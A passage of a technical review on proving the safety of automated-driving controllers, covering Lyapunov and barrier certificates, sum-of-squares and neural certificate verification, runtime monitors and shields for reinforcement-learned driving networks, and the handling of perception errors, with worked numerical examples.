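One argument is that the critical cases at a junction involve at most two other vehicles. One is approaching on a route that may cross the car's own. The other is ahead, beyond the junction, and matters because the car needs room to clear the junction. The car limits its speed at first, then accelerates once the way is clear. The whole journey is safe if the car drives safely in each situation and some simple timing conditions hold when one situation changes into another. The method assumes that the output of perception is correct.

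The safety proofs of two cars can depend on each other. A car waiting at a junction that must travel 16 m to get across needs four seconds if it accelerates at 2 m/s². If the speed limit on the other road is 25 m/s, an approaching car covers at most 100 m in that time, so the waiting car may cross when the nearest vehicle is 110 m away. Its proof depends on the other driver obeying the speed limit, and the other driver's proof depends on the waiting car not pulling out too late. A driver at 35 m/s would arrive after 3.1 seconds, while the first car was still in the junction.

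## How are invariants and Lyapunov functions found and checked?

Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates are both *certificates*, functions whose properties prove something about a system. Engineers check a proposed certificate by showing that a few inequalities hold in every state. To find one, they have to search among infinitely many functions, usually with little idea of what a valid one looks like.

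A system with two state variables shows the difference:

x′ = −x + xy,  y′ = −y.

Here y dies out by itself, and x dies out once y is small, so every motion ends at the target, where both are zero. Yet Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system over all states. A computer could try polynomials of ever higher degree without success. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² does work, and the check is short. If a stands for x²/(1 + x²), which is never negative and always below 1, then

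V′ = −2(a − ay + y²) = −2[(y − a/2)² + a(1 − a/4)],

which is negative everywhere except at the target.

Checking is not always this quick. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking the Lyapunov conditions for a common type of neural network is *co-NP-complete*. One state that violates the conditions is enough to refute a wrong candidate, but no known method quickly confirms every correct one. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

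### Starting from energy

The oldest method is to invent the function by hand, usually from the system's energy. Suppose that the steering in the lane-keeping example pushes the car back harder as the error grows:

e′ = s,  s′ = −e − e³ − 2s.

The terms −e and −e³ act like a stiffening spring, so the natural candidate is the kinetic energy plus the energy stored in the spring:

E = 0.5s² + 0.5e² + 0.25e⁴,  E′ = −2s².

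This is almost a Lyapunov function, but E′ is zero whenever the car has no sideways speed, even if it is half a metre off centre. The remedy is to add a term that falls in those states. The expression es + e² changes at the rate s² − e² − e⁴, so the sum

V = 1.5e² + es + 0.5s² + 0.25e⁴

has V′ = −(e² + s² + e⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target.

The energy came from physics, but the extra term was found by trial and error. The car-following invariant likewise depended on the idea of comparing stopping points. Such ideas become harder to find as the number of state variables grows.

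### Sum-of-squares programming

If a polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, it cannot be negative. Both conditions in the stiffening-spring example have this form:

V = e² + 0.5(e + s)² + (0.5e²)²,  −V′ = e² + s² + (e²)².

*Sum-of-squares programming* makes a computer search for such expressions. Engineers begin with a template whose coefficients are unknown, such as

V = pe² + qes + rs² + me⁴.

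Differentiating it along the motion gives

V′ = −qe² + (2p − 2q − 2r)es + (q − 4r)s² − qe⁴ + (4m − 2r)e³s.

Every coefficient of V′ is a weighted sum of the unknowns. The next step is to write V and −V′ in the form zᵀQz, where z is a list of simple terms, here e, s and e², and Q is a symmetric matrix. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some matrix Q that produces it has no negative eigenvalues. A solver therefore searches for the coefficients and matrices together, subject to this condition. This search is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem in which every local optimum is also a global one. In the example, one solution is p = 1.5, q = 1, r = 0.5 and m = 0.25, which gives the function found by hand.

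Often V only has to decrease inside a region, such as the set where V ≤ c. Engineers then require that

−V′ − σ(c − V)

is a sum of squares, where σ is another sum of squares. Inside the region c − V is not negative, so V′ cannot be positive there. If V and σ are both unknown, their product spoils the simple structure, and engineers usually fix one while the computer solves for the other, then swap. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues used sum-of-squares programming to find their lane-keeping barrier.

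The method requires polynomial equations of motion, but a car's equations contain sines and cosines of its heading, and tyre formulas often contain arctangents. Engineers can replace these functions with polynomials, but they must then treat the approximation error as a disturbance in the proof. The size of Q is also a problem because it grows quickly with the number of state variables. When V has degree six, Q has 9 rows for two variables, 34 for four and 1,770 for twenty.

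Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, also object that such numerical methods are sensitive to rounding and generally unsound, so what looks like a proof may not be one. For example, the computer may return a matrix with a tiny negative eigenvalue that it has rounded to zero. A separate exact check can catch this error.

### A learner and a solver

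Edwards and colleagues instead combine two programs, a *learner* and a *solver*. The learner adjusts a candidate function until it satisfies the conditions at a set of sample states. The solver then searches the whole region for a *counterexample*, a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and tries again. If the solver proves that there is none, the candidate is a certificate. The learner doesn't have to be reliable, because only the solver's result counts as proof.

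For the original lane-keeping system, where s′ = −e − 2s, one round might start with the learner proposing q = 0 in the template V = e² + qes + s².

1. The candidate V = e² + s² has V′ = −4s². The solver returns the state e = 0.5, s = 0, where V′ is zero instead of negative.
2. In that state, V′ equals −0.25q, so the learner has to increase q. It proposes q = 1.
3. The new candidate V = e² + es + s² has V′ = −(e² + 2es + 3s²) = −[(e + s)² + 2s²]. The solver finds no counterexample, and the loop ends.

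In practice the candidate is usually a neural network with hundreds of adjustable parameters. This *neural Lyapunov function* can take far more shapes than a low-degree polynomial. The learner reduces a penalty that grows wherever V is not positive or does not fall. For a barrier certificate, it penalises violations of the three proof obligations in the same way. Fossil, a tool by Edwards and colleagues, handles both kinds of certificate and combinations for tasks such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. It can train the controller at the same time as the certificate.

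The counterexamples determine how quickly the learner improves. In one test, Yarbrough and colleagues gave three programs the same poor candidate for a system with three state variables. All three found a counterexample in about two seconds. Two then stopped, but the researchers' own program, Hyperlyve, ran for another nine seconds and returned 221 counterexamples spread across the region, giving the learner much more to correct.

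### Checking a neural network in every state

A solver that checks an invariant or Lyapunov function must account for infinitely many states. *Satisfiability solvers* take a formula, such as "this state lies in the region and V′ is at least zero", and either find a state that satisfies it or prove that none exists. The solver dReal can handle sines, exponentials and other non-polynomial functions. It divides the region into boxes and discards those where the formula cannot hold.

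A program can calculate bounds to decide whether it can discard a box. For the last candidate to work, e² + 2es + 3s² has to be positive. In the box where e lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and s between −0.2 and 0, e² is at least 0.16, 2es is at least −0.24 and 3s² is at least zero, so the sum is at least −0.08. The true minimum is about 0.11, but this bound is too low to prove that the expression is positive, because it combines the lowest values of the three terms, which never occur together. The program therefore splits the box, and after three splits the lower bounds are positive in all four pieces.

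*Bound propagation* carries such limits through a neural network layer by layer, and *branch and bound* is the repeated splitting. Tools such as α,β-CROWN use sloping limits, which are tighter than constant ones and require fewer splits. Splitting becomes difficult with more variables because the number of boxes grows exponentially. If each variable has to be divided into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 boxes and four give 100 million.

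Another approach uses the structure of *ReLU* networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Mixed-integer programming* represents whether each neuron is on or off with a variable that can only be 0 or 1, and the rest of the network with linear equations and inequalities. The computer then finds the maximum change in V over all states in a cell. If the maximum is negative, V falls everywhere in the cell. Bound propagation also helps by identifying neurons that are always on or always off in the cell, which don't need such a variable.

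The program can also list every combination of on and off neurons that occurs. Each combination corresponds to a region with flat sides, and inside it V is a linear function plus a constant. For the original lane-keeping system, four neurons are enough to compute

V = |e| + 2|e + s|.

The lines e = 0 and e + s = 0 divide the states into four regions. Where e and e + s are both positive, V = 3e + 2s, so

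V′ = 3s + 2(−e − 2s) = −e − (e + s),

which is negative. Where e is positive and e + s is negative, V = −e − 2s and V′ = −e + 3(e + s), which is negative too. The other two regions are mirror images, so V is a Lyapunov function.

Hyperlyve does this for deep networks. It starts in one region and crosses each side to find the neighbouring regions, until none is left. V is linear within each region, so checking that it is positive at the corners is sufficient. Hyperlyve then uses branch and bound to show that V decreases. Because the slope of V is constant within a region, only the equations of motion can make the bounds loose.

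### What happens at the target

Computers usually calculate with rounded numbers, but the Lyapunov conditions allow no rounding error at the target, where V and V′ are both exactly zero. One thousandth of a unit away, a typical V′ is around −0.000001, and a solver with a coarser tolerance cannot distinguish this from zero. Barrier certificates have the same problem if h′ is zero on the boundary.

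Numerically robust proof rules solve this by requiring slightly less at the target and slightly more elsewhere. *ε-stability* has the same definition as stability, except that it ignores distances smaller than ε. To prove it, engineers use two balls around the target, an outer one of radius ε and a smaller inner one. An *ε-Lyapunov function* satisfies three conditions:

- Outside the outer ball, V is at least some positive number α.
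- Inside the inner ball, V is at most some number β below α.
- Outside the inner ball, V falls at some minimum rate γ or faster.

A motion that starts in the inner ball can't leave the outer one. V would have to rise from β or less to α or more on the way out, but it falls along any motion between the balls.

For lane keeping, take V = 1.5e² + es + 0.5s² and let the balls have radii of 0.01 and 0.003, corresponding to errors of 1 cm and 3 mm. V is at least 0.000029 outside the outer ball and at most 0.000016 inside the inner one. Outside the inner ball, V falls by at least 0.000009 per second. A solver accurate to one millionth can confirm these bounds. The proof shows that the car ends up within a centimetre of the centre line and stays there. V may rise inside the inner ball, so the proof allows a small permanent wobble and does not guarantee that the car settles exactly on the line.

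For barriers, the strict rule requires h to be at least ε in every starting state and to rise at a minimum rate wherever it equals ε. This still proves full safety, because the set where h is at least ε is invariant and lies inside the safe set. A looser rule lets the state leave that smaller set for a limited time, provided h stays above zero and the state then returns well inside the smaller set. Under this rule the smaller set doesn't have to be invariant, but the solver has to calculate the motion over that time.

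Under both rules, a confirmation from a solver like dReal is always correct despite its rounding, and some finite precision is enough to confirm any function that satisfies the rules. But not every valid certificate satisfies them. In car following, for example, the stopping margin stays exactly constant while both cars brake at their limits, so the strict barrier rule fails. KeYmaera X can still prove that invariant because it uses exact algebra.

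Researchers have applied the strict barrier rule to an engine controller similar to the one Aréchiga and colleagues studied. The model is highly nonlinear and has four state variables: the pressure in the intake manifold, the relative air-to-fuel ratio, the controller's estimate of the pressure, and a running total of past errors. The barrier is a polynomial of degree four, and the solver confirmed the condition on its boundary.

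Many tools leave out a small area around the target when they check V. Hyperlyve excludes states within 0.000001 of the target, while the tools that Yarbrough and colleagues compare it with exclude between 0.0001 and 0.1. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, cover this area with a separate proof. They add a quadratic term to the neural network and choose it so that, near the target, V′ is a negative multiple of the squared distance plus much smaller terms. They then use algebra to find a ball around the target in which V must decrease, and use dReal to check the rest of the region.

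### What recent tools have certified

The table lists results from 2025 and 2026. The times all come from different computers, and those for Ledesma Martin and Pauli and for Yarbrough and colleagues include training, so only large differences in time are informative.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a controller together with its certificate. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) replace the proof with a statistical estimate.

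| Work | System | State variables | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | Oscillator | 2 | Shown only as a plot | Not given |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Area of 821 (angle × angular speed) | 259 s |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | Area of 56 (metres × radians) | 73 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | Joint angles up to 22.5° either way | 3,194 s |
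| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic spreading through a network | 10 | The whole chosen domain | 77 s |
| Zanotta and colleagues | Linear test system | 500 | Statistical estimate only | Under 600 s |

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos train their network to enlarge the certified region directly. They count a grid point if every state with an equal or lower V satisfies the decrease condition, and reward the network for a higher count. The solver then checks a small square around each point. If a square fails, they remove its point and every point with a higher V.

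Ledesma Martin and Pauli use "structured" networks, which means that V is positive by design and only its decrease needs checking. In their best design, V also lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the target, which prevents very elongated regions. After certifying an initial region, they check successive rings around it until one fails. For the pendulum, this design certified on average two and a half times as much area as a plain quadratic function did. For the vehicle, however, the quadratic function certified more than twice as much area as the best neural network, in half the time.

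The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. The epidemic model has ten and took just over a minute, while the robot arm has four and took 53 minutes. The arm's equations are more complicated, and its controller is a neural network with four layers of 64 neurons. Most of the arm's time went into finding the certificate, since checking the finished one took 143 seconds.

Yarbrough and colleagues also ran two other verifiers on their finished certificates. Both timed out after an hour on the epidemic models with seven or more variables, which Hyperlyve checked in about three seconds. But the certificate networks came from Hyperlyve's own training loop and had the structure it exploits, so the comparison probably favours it.

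### What a statistical certificate claims

Zanotta and colleagues estimate the largest value of V′ instead of proving a bound on it. Their program starts many random searches that tend to climb towards states with a high V′, divides the results into groups, and keeps the highest value from each. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how such maxima are distributed. The program fits this distribution to the maxima to estimate the highest value V′ can reach. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for that estimate and accepts the region if the limit is below zero and the data fit the distribution well enough.

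The researchers therefore claim, at a stated confidence level, that V falls throughout the region if several assumptions hold. The searches must have explored the important states thoroughly, V′ must have isolated peaks of a regular shape instead of plateaus, and the groups must be large enough for the theory to apply. A separate proof must also cover the states nearest the target. The researchers acknowledge that, in general, a finite number of searches can't confirm that the important states were explored thoroughly. They call the result "a conditional statistical certificate rather than an unconditional probabilistic guarantee". A narrow peak that every search missed would invalidate the certificate, and the program would give no warning.

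For the same polynomial on an oscillator with two state variables, exact sum-of-squares checking certified 95% of the true region of attraction, and the statistical method accepted 83% at 99% confidence. In a comparison with a ten-minute limit, satisfiability solvers handled neural networks with at most 10 state variables, sum-of-squares programming handled 20, and the statistical method handled 500. However, the test with 500 variables used a linear system, for which standard software can calculate an exact quadratic Lyapunov function. It shows that the sampling is fast, but not that the method works for a complicated nonlinear system of that size.

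The confidence level describes the estimate, not the risk of leaving the region. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) prove a bound on that risk in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, for random disturbances that fade to zero at the target. If V falls on average throughout the set where V is below c, a motion that starts with value V₀ stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − V₀/c. For V₀ = 0.1 and c = 0.5625, this bound is 82%. A satisfiability solver checks the condition in every state, so the only uncertainty is in the disturbances.

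### How far this is from a car in traffic

The only vehicle in the table travels at 2 m/s around a circle with a radius of 10 m. Its state is its distance from the path and its heading angle. The model assumes that the wheels roll exactly in the direction they point, which is reasonable at walking pace but not at motorway speeds.

Models grow quickly as they become more realistic. Lane keeping has four state variables, and forward speed, steering angle and brake delay bring the total to seven. Each nearby vehicle adds at least four more for its position, heading and speed, so a model with three neighbouring vehicles has at least 19, almost twice as many as the largest nonlinear system in the table. The three other drivers can also accelerate and steer freely, which adds six disturbances that the solver has to cover in every state. The systems in the table have no such disturbances. Tyre forces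 add sharp nonlinearities, and a neural network controller adds thousands of neurons or more.

Engineers can avoid much of this growth by dividing the problem. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues used a contract to separate steering from speed control, and Loos and colleagues built up a safety proof for a motorway from proofs about pairs of cars. Each part then has few enough variables for a solver or a proof by hand.

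Hand-made certificates can also leave the car's properties as symbols, as Prebet and colleagues' car-following theorem does, so that one proof can cover different values. A learned certificate is a list of numbers for one model, so if the car's mass or speed changes, engineers have to check it again and may have to search for a new one.

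## Can the guarantee hold when a neural network drives?

Many experimental driving systems choose their actions with a neural network trained by *reinforcement learning*. During training, the network tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good driving. The trained network has thousands of parameters but no readable rule such as "brake when the stopping margin is below 15 m". However, a proof of a control envelope covers every controller that stays within the envelope, so engineers can rely on it without understanding how the network works, provided they ensure that the network's actions stay inside.

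### Three ways to use a proved envelope

A *runtime monitor* tests, while the car drives, whether an action agrees with the proved model. In car following, it checks that the stopping margin is large enough for the chosen acceleration, and it accepts full braking everywhere in the invariant set. A tool called ModelPlex derives such tests automatically from a controller written in dL. Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to use them with a neural network:

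- **Monitor with fallback:** if the monitor rejects the network's preferred action, the software replaces it with a proved fallback, such as braking.
- **Shield:** the software removes every action that the monitor rejects and takes the one the network ranks highest among the rest.
- **Prior verification:** before the car drives, engineers prove that the monitor would accept the network's action in every state of the invariant set.

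Suppose the cars are 72 m apart at the example's starting speeds, and the network assigns 60% probability to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to braking. Accelerating requires 77.3 m, so the monitor rejects it. A monitor with fallback then makes the car brake, whereas a shield lets it hold its speed, which requires only 70.9 m. Both methods treat the network as a black box, so its size doesn't matter. A shield can also operate during training, which lets the network learn without crashing.

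Prior verification relies on a theorem. Let g(s) be the action that the network chooses in state s. If

for every state s in the invariant set, the monitor accepts g(s),

then the safety guarantee of the model also holds for the car that the network drives. The reason is the same induction as before, because the network only ever chooses actions that the proved controller could also have chosen. At 60 m in the example, only braking is acceptable. A network that holds its speed there violates the condition, even if the driver ahead never brakes and no crash follows.

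The network in the highway study scores three actions: braking, holding the speed and accelerating. Other software turns the highest-scoring action into an acceleration. Prebet and colleagues first proved in KeYmaera X that a controller of this kind can do only what their original controller could. They then simplified the theorem's condition so that it involves only positions, speeds and scores, and proved the simpler version equivalent under stated assumptions about the surrounding software. The simpler condition still contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so they used their own verifier, NCubeV. If a network fails, NCubeV can list every region of states in which the network chooses an unacceptable action.

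A network that passed this check would need neither a monitor nor a fallback on the road. That would be useful for tasks with no obvious safe fallback.

### Two networks that failed the check

Prebet and colleagues used highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. The networks supplied with the case study were unsuitable because their "brake" command lowers a target speed instead of slowing the car directly. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. They therefore trained a new network whose commands directly brake the car, hold its speed or accelerate it.

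NCubeV took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of counterexamples. The researchers started the simulator from states in these regions and found 538 crashes in its ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. When they made the car ahead brake hard, they found 3,593 crashes.

The researchers also ran 1,000 tests from starting states sampled inside the invariant set. The car ahead braked hard, and the ego car had only the weakest braking that the model guarantees. The network crashed in 996 runs on its own and in none with either the monitor or the shield, which raised its average reward from 5.44 to 16.47. In ordinary traffic, the protection reduced performance only slightly. The unprotected network's average reward there was 17.63, and the researchers report that the shield matched the best result in both kinds of traffic. The two methods led to different driving styles, since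 the shielded car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps and the monitored car never did.

The researchers then trained a second network under harsher conditions. In each control round, a surrounding car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the starting states lay inside the invariant set. They also simplified the task by giving the ego car a fixed braking rate of 5 m/s². Because verification time grows exponentially with network size, they used only two layers of 16 neurons.

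| Result | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found from counterexamples, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from counterexamples, hard braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The retrained network does very well in random tests but still fails verification. Both results can be true because 1,000 runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for starting states like those sampled. The verifier also searches for failures in states that random sampling rarely produces.

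The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is, because a region may be large or tiny. The first check also covered two cars, while the second covered up to five and assumed that each additional car ahead was faster than the one behind it. The table therefore does not show that retraining removed only a quarter of the danger. But the theorem allows no counterexamples, so neither network has a guarantee on its own. The first network, which drives far worse, does have one when a correctly implemented monitor supervises it.

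### Faults in the simulator

Prebet and colleagues trace the first network's failures largely to its training. The simulator controls the surrounding cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which was originally developed to study congestion. These cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The simulator also always gave the ego car its maximum braking power, although the specification allows for less. The verifier found many other starting states that led to crashes even in ordinary traffic, so the simulator probably sampled from only a small part of the permitted range.

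From some of the retrained network's counterexamples, the simulated car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start, which the proof rules out. This happened in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with hard braking. The cause was numerical error in the simulator, which uses Euler's method to advance the motion in short steps and treats the speed as constant during each one.

In the car-following example, a simple version of Euler's method with steps of 0.1 s calculates a stopping distance of 91.5 m for the ego car instead of 90 m, because it applies each step's initial speed to the whole step. It also overestimates the stopping distance of the car ahead, but by only about 1.25 m, so the calculated gap is about 25 cm too small when both cars have stopped. A car that would stop with 10 cm to spare under the exact equations therefore "crashes" in the simulator. With steps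 of 0.01 s, the error falls to 2.5 cm and the crash disappears. The researchers call these cases *Euler crashes*. In almost all of them, the crash that the network itself caused remained with finer steps, so the network's faults were real.

The differences between simulator and model also affected the shield. A shield of this type normally acts only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, because the proof doesn't apply otherwise. In highway-env, this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers therefore made the shield check only whether the current state was in the invariant set, and they relaxed the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. The shield's record of no crashes is thus partly an experimental result and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

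Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env is not currently a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. They acknowledge that when a model and a simulator disagree, the model may be wrong. Here they had a written specification to settle the question, but many projects do not.

### Checking the code as well as the network

The theorem about the network assumes that the surrounding software works correctly. Even a perfect network could crash the car if the code that loads it mixed up two inputs. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, a framework that checks the controller's code before the car drives, and applies it to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

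The framework first computes a controlled invariant set for each task. It then checks that, from every state in the set, the code's command keeps the system in the set under any permitted disturbance. For conventional controllers, it does this with a *bounded model checker*, a program that explores every possible execution of the code for a limited number of steps. Earlier methods used such checkers to look several steps ahead, and their running time generally grew exponentially with the number of steps. CoCoSaFe needs to check only one step, because if every step that starts in the set also ends in it, the system never leaves the set.

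When the controller is a neural network, the framework uses a model checker to examine the code that loads and runs the network, and a dedicated verifier such as Marabou to examine the network itself. Nenchev and colleagues checked seven types of controller, both conventional and neural, and each check took minutes.

The framework links the steering and speed controllers with a contract, like the one that Xu, Grizzle and colleagues used. The cruise controller has to keep the speed low enough for the tyres to hold the car in a bend:

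v ≤ √(gμ/κ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and κ is the curvature, or one divided by the bend's radius. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the limit is 28 m/s for a radius of 100 m and 14 m/s for a radius of 25 m. For lane keeping, the safe set shrinks as the speed rises. The framework therefore divides the speed range into bands and uses the set for the highest speed in each band. A single set for the car's top speed would also be valid, but it would exclude many safe states at lower speeds.

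The check is demanding because the controller has to behave safely from every state in the set. Near the edge of the largest possible set, only very hard braking or steering keeps the car inside. A smooth controller may therefore fail the check because of states it would never reach from a normal start. Engineers can choose a smaller set, but the guarantee then covers fewer situations.

CoCoSaFe also assumes perfect perception, reliable low-level control of the engine, brakes and steering, and a controller that does not change over time, which rules out a network that keeps learning on the road. Its calculations concern the car's state at regular sampling times, but the distance between cars can be smaller between samples. If two cars are closing at 1 m/s and the rear one brakes 4 m/s² harder than the front one, the gap is the same after half a second as at the start, but 12.5 cm smaller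 halfway through. Nenchev and colleagues state that the proofs carry over to the continuous motion because they use exact equations to get from one sample to the next, but those equations do not prevent this dip. An engineer would have to add a margin for it.

They also write that a controller is implicitly stable if it keeps the car in the invariant set. This is true only in the weak sense that the errors stay bounded. In the undamped lane-keeping example, the car stays in the invariant set but weaves from side to side forever.

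### Shields that learn how well the brakes work

A fixed shield has to allow for the worst case of anything its designers do not know, so it often intervenes when the network's action would have been safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shield measure unknown quantities and relax its limits accordingly. Experts prove in advance that the controller is safe for any bounds on these quantities, provided the bounds are correct. The shield can then permit more actions as its information improves, without a new proof.

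In one of their models, a train's actual acceleration is a = θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The same idea works for a car. Suppose the software can command braking at 6 m/s², and initially θ is known only to be at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.3 m/s². The guaranteed braking is then 0.8 × 6 − 0.3 = 4.5 m/s², so the shield reserves 100 m to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements tighten these bounds to 0.95 and 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 5.6 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 80 m.

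Measurements are noisy, so bounds based on them can only be correct with high probability. Suppose a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and engineers accept a one in 100 million chance that a bound is wrong. A bound from one reading then needs an allowance of 2.8 m/s², which is too large to be useful for estimating braking strength. Averaging 100 independent readings of the same quantity reduces the allowance to 0.28 m/s².

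Each estimate uses up part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of error that the engineers will tolerate. When the budget runs out, the shield stops making estimates and keeps its existing bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe for unlimited time with a probability of at least one minus the budget. A learned program may choose when to use the budget and which readings to combine, but it must not have access to the readings' values beforehand. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable ones. For a similar reason, the shield cannot reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

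The researchers tested trains, a robot and an aircraft, but no cars. The table shows the average reward after training, over three runs. A fixed shield uses only the initial bounds.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
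| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The fixed shield greatly reduced the reward in every task. Adaptation recovered between about half and nearly all of the lost reward in the train and aircraft tasks, and all of it in the robot task. The robot could not succeed without adaptation, because a shield that is never updated with the bridge's location can never let it cross the river. With adaptation, the robot learned to approach the water, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

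Shielding added less than 15% to the training time, but the human effort was larger. The five experiments required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could complete each of the remaining five in under an hour. Finding a suitable model and invariant still takes expert knowledge.

In the braking example, the guarantee assumes that θ and φ stay constant. If the brakes overheat after the shield has measured them, the old bounds may be wrong, and the safety budget does not account for that. The guarantee also assumes that the errors in the readings are independent and follow the specified distribution. Even a small risk adds up over many trips. Four of the five experiments allowed an error probability of one in ten million per episode. At that rate, a fleet making a million trips a day could have a bad estimate on one trip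 every ten days on average, although most bad estimates would probably not cause a crash.

### Using barriers as a training reward

A shield or filter corrects a network's actions but does not necessarily make the network itself safer. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) instead used control barrier functions to calculate the reward during training. They wanted to avoid the heavy computation that a filter requires when many vehicles interact and each vehicle's constraints depend on the others.

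At each step, the training program evaluates the barrier conditions for the actions the vehicles have chosen. It penalizes only violations, in proportion to their size, up to a maximum of 1. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a barrier value of −0.05 gives a penalty of 0.25, and any value below −0.2 gives a penalty of 1. The program averages the penalties for other vehicles, the left road edge and the right road edge, then adds a reward for moving forward.

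The researchers trained the networks in a simulated four-way intersection with small vehicles that drove at up to 1 m/s. They compared the barrier reward with two common alternatives. One penalises short distances between vehicles, and the other penalises a short time to collision, assuming both vehicles keep their current velocity. The tests lasted 60 s and used no filter. The vehicles together earned one point for each completed crossing and lost one for each collision, with a deduction for uncomfortable driving.

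| Training reward | Average score over all settings | Best score | Filter correction needed by the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier conditions | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows how strongly a barrier filter would have corrected the network's actions. The main advantage of the barrier reward is that it works well without careful tuning. Its scores varied much less between settings than those of the alternatives. The alternatives' averages include many poorly chosen settings, and among the best networks, the barrier reward led the time-to-collision reward by only about 10%.

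None of these networks has a safety guarantee. A penalty only discourages violations, and a large enough reward for progress can outweigh it. For example, with nine other vehicles at the intersection, heading straight for one of them reduces the reward by at most 1/9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.04 per step, because the program averages the penalties. Driving forward at full speed adds as much as 0.1. The test score also combines crossings and collisions, so ten crossings with one collision count the same as nine with none.

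Adding a filter after training would not by itself provide the missing proof. The barriers here measure the distance between vehicles and to the road edges, and they can accept states in which failure is already unavoidable, as in the car-following example. Engineers would first have to prove that the vehicles can always satisfy the barrier conditions. After that, a network trained with this reward might need fewer corrections from the filter and lose less performance.

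## What happens when the car misjudges what it sees?

The proofs so far assume that the controller has the true distances and speeds, but in practice it acts on estimates from cameras, radar and other sensors. Under the car-following theorem, the ego car may hold its speed at the example's starting speeds if the true distance is at least 70.9 m, but the theorem does not cover a controller that does so based on an estimated distance of 70.9 m.

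### Errors with a known limit

Suppose the distance estimate is wrong by at most 3 m and each speed estimate by at most 1 m/s. The sensors report 30 m/s for the ego car and 25 m/s for the car ahead. In the worst case the true speeds are 31 m/s and 24 m/s, and the cars are 3 m closer than reported. To hold its speed, the ego car then needs a reported distance of at least

3 + 5 + 15.5 + 96.1 − 36 = 83.6 m.

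The last three numbers are the distance the ego car covers in half a second, its stopping distance, and the stopping distance of the car ahead. The errors add 12.7 m to the required distance, and more than half of that comes from the error in the ego car's speed. If the controller ignored the errors and held the car's speed at a reported distance of 70.9 m, the ego car could hit a hard-braking car ahead at more than 11 m/s.

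Each control step again preserves the invariant if the controller brakes whenever no other command is safe in every state consistent with its estimates. Estimation errors with a known limit therefore increase the following distance, but the safety guarantee still holds.

### Missed vehicles

In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein distinguish uncertainty about whether an object exists, what type it is, and where it is and how fast it is moving. The calculation above deals only with position and speed. If the software misses the car ahead altogether, the controller accelerates as it would on an empty road. Adding a margin in metres can't prevent this, because there is no distance estimate to apply it to.

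Engineers can sometimes treat such an error as a limit on detection range. If the software never misses a vehicle within 100 m, then when it detects nothing, a stationary vehicle could still be just over 100 m away. With the example's brakes and control period, the ego car may then drive at up to 28 m/s. The proof works again, but only if the software never misses a vehicle within 100 m, even in fog. That condition is demanding, since Fränzle and Hein write that detection rates often drop below two thirds in poor visibility.

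### Perception contracts

Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed *perception contracts* to connect a safety proof to a neural network that nobody can specify directly. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the closed loop still satisfies its safety requirement, for example by staying in an invariant set.
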